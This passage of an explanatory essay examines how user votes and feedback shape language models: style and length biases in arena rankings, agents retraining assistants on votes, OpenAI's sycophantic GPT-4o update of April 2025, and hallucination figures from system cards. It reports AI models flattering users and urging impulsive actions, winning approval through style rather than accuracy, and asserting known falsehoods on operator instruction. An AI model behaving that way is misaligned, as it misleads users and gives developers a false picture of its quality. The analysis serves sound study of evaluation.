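Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking with benchmarks that do not use votes. If style were only a bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to those benchmarks. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. But controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, from 0.717 to 0.703. Controlling for length and language as well lowered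 it to 0.635. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models, and the index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that varies only the formatting of answers. The experiment would distinguish between the two explanations much better than any adjustment to existing votes.

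Developers face a similar choice when they correct an AI judge. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that removing a feature that both people and the judge value can make the two agree less. Lower agreement is a problem for a developer who wants to predict votes, but it may be acceptable to one who thinks the voters are wrong.

### How much accuracy counts

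Neither kind of ranking shows whether voters reward true answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, added accuracy to a model of about 128,000 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. The researchers then estimated how much reward an answer loses at each score, holding fixed its style and the model that wrote it. The win rates in the table are calculated from those losses.

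| Accuracy score of the less accurate answer | Loss of reward | Win rate of an answer scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Accuracy had the largest effect in the model, but most of that effect came from very bad answers. Answers that scored 6 or 7 for accuracy could contain a minor error or an unsupported claim, and voters penalised them only lightly.

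An answer one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times as long judging by the spread of lengths in the data, gains 0.39, which corresponds to a 60% win rate. With that much extra length, an answer with a score of 7 would beat a perfect shorter one 52% of the time, while an answer with a score of 3 would win only 29%. By this estimate, extra length can outweigh a small factual error but not a large one. Answers lost 0.10 for tentative wording, so voters slightly penalised doubt even when answers were equally accurate.

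The accuracy scores are imperfect. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of responses in the same broad group (low, middle or high) as the first, but it put more than half of the first judge's middle group elsewhere. Random mistakes of this kind make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is, particularly in the middle of the scale. The longer answer may also have been more complete, which the accuracy score does not measure. A false claim that both the judge and the voter accepted would not show up in these results.

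The weight on accuracy also varied. It was lower for prompts that tend to attract long, heavily formatted answers, where a perfectly accurate answer would beat one scoring 7 for accuracy only 54% of the time. According to the fitted model, 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, but a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the data equally well.

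Fradkin and colleagues also simulated how much a model could gain by matching its style to each user's taste. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro which style each simulated user liked, and the fitted model predicted that the resulting answers would beat ordinary ones 68% of the time. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and hardly any from accuracy. This is unsurprising because the instructions concerned only style, but it shows how many votes a model could win without becoming more accurate. Links alone provided 42% of the gain, and the fitted model counts a link in an answer's favour even if the linked page doesn't exist.

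### Training on arena votes

Voters in a smaller arena showed a stronger raw preference for longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. Conference visitors and people online then compared the assistants. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

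The 72% figure does not adjust for quality, and some of these assistants gave very short answers. The lowest-rated one typically wrote 61 tokens, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. Many voters may simply have wanted a complete answer. When the researchers estimated the effects of length and formatting together, the weight on length was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a second round of voting, the weight on length was 0.39, while the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. About 1,000 votes show that people favoured longer answers, but they are too few to determine how much of that preference came from length itself.

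Between the two rounds, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. In ratings adjusted for style, eight of the ten assistants then moved closer to NVIDIA's own assistant, which was built from the same base model. The terse assistant gained the most, closing 172 points of a 207-point gap as its typical answer grew to 508 tokens. Another gained 98 points with no real change in length, so longer answers can't explain all of the improvement.

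Benchmark scores hardly changed. The median change was two points on a scale where the base model is 0 and NVIDIA's assistant is 100, and assistants that gained more votes did not gain more on the benchmarks. With only ten assistants, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. The agents were also free to use other training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. Still, the results suggest that a developer can satisfy voters much better without making a model noticeably more capable.

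### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' reactions can change how a released assistant behaves, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each click rates a single answer, and any flattery in that answer is directed at the person rating it. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy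 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the training did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and released the update.

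Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials go well. It had previously used hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. Its later system card for GPT-5 (OpenAI) reports progress in reducing hallucination and sycophancy.

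The episode is good evidence that user approval can rise while an assistant gets worse, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for the same update without the thumbs signal. It also gave no figures for factual accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how often the flattery included agreeing with false claims.

### Factual accuracy in system cards

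Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The figures below come from recent cards and vary widely because the tests differ.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | 0.8% of claims incorrect; 5.8% of responses with a major error |
| GPT-5 (October 2025 version) | SimpleQA | 44% correct; hallucination rate 52% |
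| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | SimpleQA Verified | 70.2% correct |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AA-Omniscience | 70.8% correct |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic, in 12 languages | 12.1% incorrect |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as reported by Aigazine. An AI grader with web access checked the responses. Most everyday prompts ask about things a good model can answer correctly, so few claims are wrong. But each response makes several claims, so errors affect a larger share of responses than of claims. The share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% in GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% in GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% in a later version.

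The 4,000 or so questions in SimpleQA are much harder. According to OpenAI, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 that concerned sensitive conversations lowered the model's accuracy on this test from 46% to 44% and raised its hallucination rate from 49% to 52%.

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Google made SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and ECLeKTic, whose questions cover topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one language. AA-Omniscience covers 42 economically important fields.

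As the TruthRL results showed, a model that guesses more often can get more questions right and more wrong. AA-Omniscience therefore also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy but 15th on this second measure.

The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar trade-off. When answering from memory, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found it more likely than recent Claude models to assert something false, despite having the correct information, when an operator instructed it to and the harm seemed low. A test of knowledge would not detect that kind of falsehood. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers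 found these versions, which followed in November, to be clearer communicators, which is an improvement in style.

Some published scores are hard to interpret even with the model's system card. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the model's best score across levels of reasoning effort, but users may not get the level that produced it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

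Comparing two released models also can't show what preference learning contributed. OpenAI says it trains its assistants first on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then with many reward signals at once. These signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the company's written rules, and whether users like the answers. Researchers could compare the final InstructGPT model with one that had only supervised fine-tuning, but a comparison between successive releases has no such baseline. Mythos 5.1 might decline fewer questions because raters disliked refusals, because a factual reward gave less credit for "I don't know", or because of an unrelated change in training.
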